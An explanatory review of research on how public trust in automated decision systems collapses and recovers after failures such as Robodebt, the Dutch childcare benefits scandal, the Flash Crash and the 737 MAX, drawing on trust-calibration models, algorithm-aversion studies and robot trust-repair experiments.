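# How trust in automated decision systems recovers or collapses after public failures

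## What trust in an automated system means, and four public failures

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or largely determines one, about people, money or machinery. Tax offices use them to pick out claims for checking, investment firms to place orders on stock exchanges, and aircraft makers to adjust an airliner's controls in flight. Most of the time nobody outside these organisations notices. When a system fails in public, people have to decide again whether to depend on it, and often whether to depend on similar systems and the institutions behind them.

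Research on that decision goes back to the 1970s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. Most of the early work concerned operators (pilots, ships' crews and control-room workers), who could usually switch the machine off. Because benefit claimants and airline passengers usually can't, the terms developed for operators need some adapting before they apply to public scandals.

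### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution when it could harm them. A driver who is late for a train and expects a navigation app to find a way round the traffic trusts the app. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In its account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to action. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead place trust at the intention step, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Lee and See object that this could confuse trust with other influences on what people do, such as workload and self-confidence. The dispute matters little for public failures,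 because neither definition counts the act itself as trust.

Reliance is what people do, whatever they say they feel. The driver who takes the turn is relying on the app. Someone who thinks the app is hopeless may take the same turn at night in a strange town because they have nothing better to go on. Someone else may think highly of the app and never open it on the way to work. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller but don't use it, either because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

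Trustworthiness is how well the system or institution deserves to be depended on. The app's trustworthiness depends mostly on how often its routes are quicker. Lee and See's diagram of trust likewise equates trustworthiness with capability, which is too narrow for a government office because software can do what its owners want and still treat people unlawfully. Elsewhere in the review, they give three broader grounds for trusting automation: its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A debt-collection system could score well on performance, as its managers measure it, and badly on the other two.

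Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, rising and falling with its actual performance. A driver with calibrated trust follows a navigation app through the city but watches the road signs in the mountains, where the app's maps are old. On Lee and See's graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, calibrated trust is the diagonal line. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it.

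They add two properties of trust that matter after a failure. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good systems from bad ones. Someone who rates every app seven out of ten has poor resolution, and even a thorough repair will barely change that rating. "Specificity" is how far trust is limited to one part of a system or one moment in time, as when a driver trusts an app about traffic but not about parking. A passenger with very specific trust could distrust one piece of flight software and still trust the autopilot.

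Poor calibration can lead people to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, as the driver does who follows the app past a "road closed" sign. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, such as by taking the battery out of a smoke detector because toast kept setting it off. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms.

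Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without properly considering how this will affect human performance. The fault lies with whoever installed the system, and abuse can lead users into misuse or disuse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* has since applied the same distinctions to people who work with AI agents under time pressure.

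Blanket rejection is disuse on a larger scale. It means refusing or withdrawing automation as a class, including systems that work well. For example, a person might delete a navigation app after one bad route and stop using a bus timetable app too.

### The four failures

Four failures have left unusually full official records. In one of them, the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes one afternoon. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures markets, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the trigger was a firm's use of an algorithmic program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion into a market already short of buyers. He added that there was no single culprit. TraderPlanet, a financial website, quoted the official count of affected trades, and *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*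 (2010), issued jointly by the heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, the two responsible regulators, gave the timing of the first inquiry.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, documented the scheme's history in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch House of Representatives reported on its investigation in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional lawyers, followed with its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

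MCAS is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in five months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, described its early steps in the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019).

| Failure and date | What the software did | Who suffered | First official response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Placed buy and sell orders in shares and futures | Investors caught in over 20,000 trades across more than 300 securities | Regulators' staff published preliminary findings twelve days later | Chilton; TraderPlanet; Schapiro and Gensler |
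| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Compared tax records with claimants' declared income and raised debts | Benefit recipients, some 381,000 of whom later received refunds | In early 2017 ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics | Robodebt Royal Commission |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal, from 2011 | Selected applications for fraud checks | Parents, many of whom had to repay whole years of childcare allowance | After the Ombudsman's report of August 2017, officials treated the affair as an isolated case | Venice Commission; House of Representatives of the States General |
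| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | Adjusted the aircraft's flight controls | 346 people, everyone aboard two flights | Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual | FAA |

The first responses are not strictly comparable. Prices had rebounded within minutes on 6 May 2010, so the American market regulators had time to study what had happened before acting. The FAA did not have that time, and its manual changes left the 737 MAX in service. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). In Australia, the royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have dropped or drastically revised it. In the Netherlands,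 the Ombudsman had recommended compensating families, but according to the Venice Commission, officials left parents to apply for damages themselves.

The share of the harm that came from software also varies a good deal. In the Dutch case, a self-learning risk model helped choose whom to check, but the crushing debts came from an "all or nothing" reading of the law, under which a parent who could not document part of the costs owed back the full year's allowance. Tax officials applied that reading, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. The tax administration's risk profiles were outside the parliamentary inquiry's remit. Parents who came out of this trusting nobody could blame the officials and the court as well as the algorithm.

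### System, operator, regulator, class

"Trust in automation" can therefore mean trust in any of four things: the system itself, such as MCAS or a risk model; the airline or agency that operates it; the regulator or other body that is supposed to check them both; or automation as a class, such as autopilots in general or algorithms in government.

Suppose a traveller reads about the two crashes, cancels her seat on a 737 MAX, and that evening books an Airbus flight with the same airline. Her trust in one aircraft has collapsed, but she still trusts the airline. She also still trusts automation in general, since the Airbus relies heavily on flight software too. She may not have thought about the regulator.

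Research on people in organisations suggests that such splits are normal. Lee and See cite work showing that trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depends on its support and fairness. They also report that general trust and trust in a particular person do not reliably go together. These findings concern colleagues and partners, so applying them to software is an analogy, though a plausible one.

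The four are not independent, however. Hardly any passenger can inspect flight software, so trust in the aircraft depends partly on trust in whoever certified it. Lee and See make the same point about engineers, whom the public trusts because of the training and regulation behind the job rather than because anyone has checked the individual. An aircraft's failures can also reduce trust in its certifier. The US Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, credited the FAA with a historically excellent safety record, then noted that the two MAX accidents had raised concerns about its oversight and certification of aircraft.

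### Three measures of recovery

Whether trust has recovered depends on whether we measure what people say in polls, what they do, or what regulators, courts and governments permit. Any of these measures can recover while the others do not.

Polls capture trust in Lee and See's sense most closely, because they measure an attitude, but they are easy to misread. Answers to a question about "algorithms" may reflect anger at a minister, and a poll taken only after a scandal has no baseline. Laboratory studies can also lack a baseline. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, reviewed experiments on trust repair, meaning anything done to restore trust after a failure. Many of the experiments measured trust only after the attempted repair, and the intervals between failure, repair and measurement varied across studies. Measurements taken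 only after a repair can show that trust was higher after an apology than after a denial, but not that it returned to its original level.

Behaviour shows trust only where people have a choice. It is often stronger evidence for a product with competitors, but passengers may board an aircraft because it is the only one leaving that day. Welfare claimants have even less choice. The Robodebt Royal Commission describes how the government took repayments out of current benefits and tax refunds, and pursued people who had stopped claiming years before. Steady numbers of claims under such a scheme would show that people needed the money, not that they trusted the scheme.

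One advantage of institutional decisions is that they are dated and signed. On 18 November 2020, the FAA cleared the way for the 737 MAX to return to commercial service after a 20-month review, during which its administrator, Steve Dickson, took the recommended pilot training and flew the aircraft. The decision did not settle whether passengers wanted to fly on it or whether Congress trusted the process. Nearly three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) listed three bills, still under debate, to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft.

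Official approval doesn't prove that a system is trustworthy either, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to measure recovery. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Australian government agencies, reported that Robodebt's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal when responding to journalists, academics and a Senate committee. The royal commission found that the departments had given him a misleading explanation and that their staff had contributed a good deal to the report's text. In September 2019, more than two years after the report, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that the averaged income figures behind the debts could not establish a debt without further evidence.

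### Possible outcomes

A public failure can end in calibrated trust with working human oversight. Human oversight means that a person can actually understand, question, change or stop an automated decision. Robodebt had reviewers on an appeals tribunal, who set aside a number of its debts because averaged income did not prove them. The department complied in each case but otherwise carried on as before. The Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations included a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. These are reasonable things to look for in the other cases too, where pilots or exchange officials take the place of caseworkers.

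Another possible outcome is blanket rejection, in which people abandon systems that work well along with the one that failed. Withdrawing a faulty system reflects calibrated trust, which falls to match poor performance. Australia did this when it stopped raising debts solely on averaged income, a method that was inaccurate and unlawful. If an agency then refused to let software check the arithmetic on a claim form, that would be closer to blanket rejection.

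People may instead go back to relying on the system as before once news coverage fades, even though neither the system nor the checks on it have improved. Polls and passenger numbers can then look the same as they would if the system or its checks had improved. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the system itself, such as a redesign, an audit or a case in which a reviewer stopped one of its decisions.

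These outcomes can occur together, because different people hold different kinds of trust in different things. After a welfare scandal, an agency might abandon all its risk models, including the good ones, while a data protection authority gains real power to inspect other agencies' models. Claimants would still send their forms to the same office because they need the money to pay rent.

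## How trust in one system falls and is rebuilt

Each of these outcomes begins with individuals changing their minds about a system. Researchers have mostly studied this in the laboratory, where volunteers work with a drone, a robot or a forecasting program that makes a mistake, and rate their trust before and after it. Much of what they report fits simple arithmetic.

### Trust as a running score

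Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that people update after each experience. It depends on two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones, and predicted trust is a / (a + b). A success adds a fixed amount to a. A failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to b. The amounts differ from person to person, and so do the starting totals, because people have some expectation of a machine before they use it. (Strictly, a and b are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each trust rating is, and the fraction is the curve's average.)

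Suppose a driver starts with a = 8 and b = 2 for her navigation app. A quick route adds 1 to a, and a bad route adds 4 to b.

| Event | a | b | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One bad route | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Four quick routes later | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Eight quick routes later | 16 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Sixteen quick routes later | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

She needs 16 quick routes to make up for one bad one, even though a bad route counts only four times as much. At 0.80, a is four times b. The bad route added 4 to b, so a has to grow by 16 to be four times b again. In general, the number of successes needed after one failure is the old ratio of a to b multiplied by the ratio of the failure weight to the success weight. A driver who started at 0.50 would need only 4 quick routes, and one who started at 0.90 would need 36. A longer record makes the drop in trust smaller but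 doesn't reduce the number of quick routes needed to recover. If a is 80 and b is 20, one bad route lowers trust only to 0.77, but the driver still needs 16 quick routes to get back to 0.80.

Some of this asymmetry would remain even if failures carried no extra weight, because someone who already trusts a system highly learns little from another success. Starting from totals of 8 for successes and 2 for failures, a success with a weight of 1 raises trust by about 0.02, while a failure with the same weight lowers it by about 0.07.

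If the app keeps failing at a steady rate, trust eventually settles at rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where r is the share of the time the app succeeds, and s and f are the weights of a success and a failure. With the driver's weights, trust settles at 0.69 for an app that works nine times in ten and at 0.96 for one that works 99 times in a hundred. A trust rating isn't a probability, so 0.69 for an app that is right 90% of the time doesn't prove that she undertrusts it. The rise from 0.69 to 0.96 does suggest that cutting the failure rate can raise trust a lot, provided people see the results.

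Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant steered four drones while checking images for threats, with automatic alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its accuracy was helped by using each person's own ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that.

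It also didn't fit everyone. Some people, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators", gave ratings that swung far more than the alerts' record could explain. Four others, the "disbelievers", reported almost no trust throughout. Averaging the whole sample, as an opinion poll does, would hide both groups.

The model assumes the machine's ability is constant, so an old failure counts forever, even if engineers have since removed its cause. In practice, people have to decide after a public failure whether a repaired system is still the same system. Someone who believes the repair worked might reasonably start new totals, while someone who doesn't will carry the old ones forward.

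### People who only hear about failures

In this model, trust changes only with new experience. If the driver deletes the app after the bad route, her trust stays at 0.57 indefinitely. If she then reads about two more failures and counts each as though it had happened to her, her trust drops to 0.44 and then to 0.36. Other drivers may have had thousands of quick routes in the meantime, but newspapers don't report those, so her a is still 8.

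The model leaves out forgetting, so in practice her distrust may well fade. But it would be no better calibrated, because she still wouldn't know how the app performs now. Passengers face a similar problem when a regulator grounds an aircraft, because nobody can see whether it flies safely until it flies again.

An experiment with delivery robots shows how distrust can persist even among people who work with the machine. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people online to run medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, participants could let the robot work alone or steer it by remote control. The researchers then fitted a model to 16 people's choices, treating trust as either high or low. When a participant with low trust let the robot work alone and it succeeded, the estimated chance that their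 trust would then be high was 21%. When they steered it themselves, the estimated chance was zero, as they had no new evidence of how it performed alone that might have changed their minds.

*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extended the Beta model to second-hand experience. A listener compares the speaker's trust in the machine with their own, then adds to b if the speaker's trust is lower or to a if it is higher. The amount added is the gap between the two ratings, multiplied by how far the listener trusts the speaker and by the listener's general sensitivity to what others report.

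Suppose the driver with a = 8 and b = 2 has a sensitivity of 10. A friend, whom she trusts at 0.5, rates the app at 0.2. The gap is 0.6, so she adds 3 to b, and her trust in the app falls from 0.80 to 0.62. The app's maker then announces its own rating of 0.9. Her trust recovers to 0.67 if she trusts the company at 0.8, but only to 0.63 if she trusts it at 0.2. The same reassurance does little when it comes from an organisation that has already lost her trust, and many operators are in that position after a scandal.

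The evidence for this extension is modest. Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and report their ratings to each other after every session. Counting second-hand reports cut the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. But the model that counts these reports has extra adjustable numbers for each person, and the researchers measured its fit on the same ratings they had used to set those numbers, so it was likely to do better anyway. They also assumed that teammates report honestly, which is reasonable for two people sharing a bonus but less so for a company talking about its own product.

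### Algorithm aversion

Failures also carry extra weight when people choose between a machine and a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than a human. They argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Before the main task, some participants saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, some saw how their own compared, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

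Participants who had seen neither set of results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts did not differ significantly between the groups, although people's errors were larger than the model's. The effect on choices appeared in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including one where the alternative was another person's forecasts. It also held in a task about airline passenger numbers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

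Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model win. They were still among the least likely to bet on it. Among those who had seen the model win, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four studies that varied what participants saw.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues. In their studies, too, people who had not yet seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in themselves, and aversion came from watching it make mistakes. A public failure shows people an algorithm's mistakes, usually without showing whether a caseworker or a human trader would have made more.

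People are considerably less averse to using an algorithm when they have a small amount of control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to predict school students' results on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who chose the model used less than half of the adjustment they were allowed, so their forecasts stayed close to the model's and were more accurate.

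People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study with about 800 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5 and 68% by 2. In a final study, participants used the model for ten forecasts, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more tolerant of errors and more willing to continue with the model.

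Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts helps if the algorithm is good, but an operator could also use it to increase reliance on a bad one. Permission to adjust forecasts by two percentiles raised reliance about as much as permission to adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles leaves a person almost no power to correct a wrong forecast. Broader control can also make results worse. In another of the studies, people who could overrule ten of the model's twenty forecasts by any amount were much more willing to use it, but performed no better than people who could not change its forecasts.

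Participants in the 2015 studies also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The researchers suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce the aversion, but the studies did not test this. If they are right, an operator that can show how its system has changed since a failure should regain more trust than one that only promises to be careful.

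### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

One explanation for the harsh reaction is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single error does unusual damage to their trust. Researchers call this the perfect automation schema, and some of the forecasting data support it. In one study, participants who had not seen any of the model's forecasts expected it to place about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right in a ranking by airline passengers, while those who had seen some expected about 15. The model placed 6 correctly. But participants overestimated their own forecasts too, expecting to get nearly 17 states exactly right when they got about 2.

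The same data count against the related idea that people prefer a human because only a human might get a particular case exactly right. In every group, participants thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast, but many of them still chose the person.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Ching Guo, 2026) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that compared trust after a human's mistake with trust after a robot's. Forty people built figures out of blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half had a human teammate and half had Navel, a robot with a face. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left out a block and admitted the mistake afterwards. Before the third, the teammate apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions. Participants rated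 their trust after each round.

| Rating | Human teammate: rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Robot teammate: rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.94, 4.63, 5.75 | 4.75, 4.42, 5.24 |
| Competence | 6.32, 4.31, 5.96 | 6.19, 4.39, 5.81 |
| Benevolence | 5.39, 5.22, 5.58 | 3.36, 4.54, 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend | 6.10, 4.35, 5.70 | 4.71, 4.34, 4.92 |

Guo had predicted that trust would fall further after a robot's mistake than after a human's, but it fell by 0.33 points after the robot's and 1.31 after the human's. People had trusted the robot less to begin with, and after the mistake they were about equally willing to depend on either teammate, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that they forgave the robot more readily. Competence ratings started at nearly the same level for both and fell by similar amounts. The robot's benevolence rating rose, possibly because it had just taken the blame,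 and this also limited the fall in its overall score.

The Beta model behaves in much the same way. Suppose two people have equally long experience of a system, but one's trust is at 0.80 and the other's is at 0.50. A failure with a weight of 4 lowers the first person's trust by 0.23 and the second's by 0.14. The forecasting studies and the Delft experiment would then agree after all, if trust falls furthest for whichever party people expected more of, which was the model in the forecasting studies and the human in Delft.

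This account is appealing but tentative, because each Delft group had only 20 people, recruited through personal networks, and a talking robot is very different from a statistical formula. If it holds, a small drop in trust in the polls after a scandal can mean that people already expected little from the agency, rather than that they considered the failure minor.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

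In the Delft experiment, the apology, explanation and promise came together with a faultless third round, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the words. A better test compares a repair attempt with no attempt. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 such studies of robots, with 3,763 participants in total. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that repair attempts had a statistically significant effect, but one that Esterwood called "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

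Repair can look far more successful in individual experiments. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people from one university worked with a four-legged robot on two jobs modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks in one job and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. The robot first succeeded, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance.

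In the fetching task, trust on a 100-point scale was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the counting task, the figures were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8, a recovery of 38%. Unlike many of the experiments that Pak and Rovira reviewed, this one measured trust at every step, so readers can see how much the recovery percentage depends on the starting point. Participants had rated their trust at 65.3 before working with the robot, and trust after the apology in the fetching task was back to about that level.

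Every group received an apology, so some of the rebound might have happened anyway. The separate ratings suggest that the recovery was mostly in goodwill. The robot's warmth scores returned to the high 70s after the fetching task, while its competence scores reached only the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to give it another task, but only 63% were after two. Some of those who gave up on it said that two errors in two simple tasks showed that it wasn't reliable enough. That seems a sensible inference, and an apology gives no reason to revise it.

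In their hospital task, Mangalindan and colleagues compared four messages that the robot gave after a failed delivery: a short explanation, a longer one that included the remedy, an apology with a promise to do better, and a denial that it had made a mistake. The table shows the model's estimates of how trust changed after each message and, for comparison, after two other events.

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
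|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Participant steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Of the messages tested, denial best protected trust that was still high, but it didn't help once trust was gone. Only the long explanation helped much when trust was low, and its effect was about half that of a single successful delivery. These estimates come from 16 people, so the differences between messages could easily change in a larger sample. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, so the estimates describe trust in a fleet and may include some algorithmic transference, the tendency to generalise one algorithm's failure to others.

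A more basic problem is that the game's scoring rules favored steering the robot by hand. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. Since the robot succeeded 75% of the time, sending it off alone earned 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering earned. Judged by the delivery score alone, participants were right to take the controls, and a message that kept their trust high kept it higher than the robot's performance justified.

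Most of these trust-repair experiments count a higher trust rating as a success, whether or not the machine deserves it. After a public failure, the operator benefits from restored trust immediately, but the people who depend on the system benefit only if the fault has been fixed. An explanation that lets outsiders check the fix helps both groups. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to hide a robot's fault, but their results show why an organisation might be tempted to do so. In their game, nobody later exposed a denial as false.

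### Competence failures and integrity failures

A false denial would make the failure larger and turn it from a failure of competence into one of integrity. A competence failure is an error made in good faith, such as when a program misreads a room number. An integrity failure involves concealment, dishonesty or disregard for the people harmed. A competence failure can lead to an integrity failure. Robodebt's averaging method produced inaccurate debts, and officials later gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of the scheme. The robotaxi company Cruise turned a crash into an integrity failure by withholding information from regulators.

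Running totals are a natural way to judge competence, because one failure among a thousand successes helps people estimate how often to expect another. If an organisation conceals a failure, people have reason to doubt the thousand successes too, since the same organisation may have counted them. If the driver at 8 and 2 learns that her app's maker covered up a bad route, she might add 4 to b and also discard half of her good experiences. Her trust would then fall to 0.40, rather than to 0.57 if she only added to b. Guo and Yang's model doesn't subtract past experiences, which may be one reason it suits trust in drones better than trust in ministries.

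*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this distinction in a simulated military mission. A virtual partner, either human or robot, led the way and warned of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had taken the fastest route despite knowing the risk. The first explanation restored participants' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only their ratings of its ability. Whether the partner was human or robot made no difference.

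The partner who chose the risky route was honest about it, but had put the mission ahead of the participant's safety. Many decisions behind automated systems look similar once an inquiry has examined them, because someone set a threshold, skipped a check or accepted an error rate in exchange for speed or savings. Explaining such a decision fully may convince people that the organisation is capable, but also confirm that it was willing to let them bear the risk.

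An explanation can help restore trust when the system's choice was defensible. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a robot teammate in a firefighting game refused to help the player with a fire because it was getting someone out of the building. Half of the 38 players got the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Trust on a ten-point scale dropped about equally at first, from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it.

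Ratings of the robot's integrity rose among players who got the explanation and fell among those who didn't. The two groups differed less on a longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell by 5.79 points with the explanation and by 6.35 without it. The explanation was also true and reflected well on the robot, which had been rescuing somebody, and few organisations in a scandal can offer one like that.

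Webb and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. Sarah Sebo and colleagues found that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to incompetence. Bai and Chen compared explanations for a robot's failure to follow a person's directions, and found that blaming outside circumstances repaired the most trust and admitting an integrity problem repaired the least. An organisation that admits an integrity failure can therefore regain less trust in the short run than one that makes an excuse. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show what happens when they discover that an excuse was false.

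### What short experiments leave out

Most of these sessions lasted between 20 minutes and two hours. Naderi and colleagues call for field trials lasting days or weeks, but even those would be brief compared with Robodebt, which ran for four years. Over a longer period, people could see many more successes than an experiment can show them, forget the failure, or find out that officials had known about it all along. These would push trust in different directions, so it isn't safe to assume that trust recovers in public the same way it does in the laboratory, only more slowly.

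Participants also knew at once when the machine had failed. Guo and Yang list this as an assumption of their model, along with the assumption that each result is a plain success or failure. People who received a Robodebt notice often couldn't tell whether the figure was right, and the scheme's legality was disputed for years. Its supporters could count each repayment as a success while critics counted it as a failure, and the model can't be used to resolve that disagreement because it updates trust only after a result has been classified.

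The stakes were also tiny, such as a few dollars' bonus, some foam bricks or points in a game. The Beta model gives every failure by the same machine the same weight, and nobody can estimate from a misplaced block how much weight people give to an air crash that kills everyone on board. No participant depended on the machine for rent or had to keep using it after the session. Some of the strongest measures in these experiments were whether people chose their own forecasts or declined to give the robot another task, and a benefit claimant has no equivalent choice.

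In most of the robot experiments, the machine that failed was also the one that apologised. After a public failure, a minister or chief executive usually speaks, and people may distrust that person for reasons unrelated to the software. They may also want compensation, an inquiry or the removal of the manager responsible. None of the experiments tested these remedies, so they give no estimate of how Robodebt's refunds affected trust in the agency that took the money.

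## How one failure affects trust in other systems

The experiments so far measured trust in the machine that had failed, or in another from the same fleet. A public failure can also reduce trust in systems that had no part in it. Someone in Kentucky who reads that a program in Arkansas wrongly cut disabled people's care may start to worry about whatever program Kentucky uses, even if a different company wrote it. Whether she is right to worry depends on what the two programs have in common, and people seldom learn that from the news.

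### Algorithmic transference

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. They named this effect algorithmic transference and tested it in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They preregistered each study, recording their plans before collecting data.

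In one study, 205 people read a news article, based on a real one, about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32, without explanation, after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated the same for a person working for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 after the algorithm's failure and 4.84 after the person's.

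People generalised failures more when judging an algorithm than when judging a person, by a modest half a point in two groups. A nationally representative sample read about errors in Universal Credit, a British benefit, and then judged social security calculations in Arkansas. They rated the algorithm 4.81 and the person 4.30. People who worked or had trained in technology gave ratings of 5.30 and 4.78 when asked about fraud checks. In another study, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not predict how much people generalised, but discomfort with new technology did. The gap was reliable only among people who scored above about 3.2 on a five-point discomfort scale.

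The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Nobody rated Kentucky's algorithm without first reading about Arkansas, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand. In several studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77 in the largest study. But the stated error rate covered all calculations, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms made a disproportionate share of the errors.

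### Why people expect other algorithms to fail

Longoni and colleagues think that people see algorithms as outsiders and tend to see outsiders as alike. In the largest study, 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms or people doing this work around the country were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. However, participants rated similarity after predicting errors, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their predictions.

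A further experiment, with 403 people, is more convincing because it changed the perceived similarity directly. Some participants also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Expected failure for the second algorithm was 5.28 without this note and 4.64 with it. For a second person it was 4.39 without the note and 4.45 with it, so the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 to 0.19. It's hard to see why a note about contractors would have made so much difference if participants simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard.

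The effect also disappeared when a person made the final decision. In this study, 304 people read about wrong disability payments in Michigan and then rated a plan for Ohio. They gave 5.39 to an algorithm that would decide alone, 4.30 to an algorithm that made a first calculation for a human decision-maker, and 4.60 to a person when a person had also made the Michigan errors.

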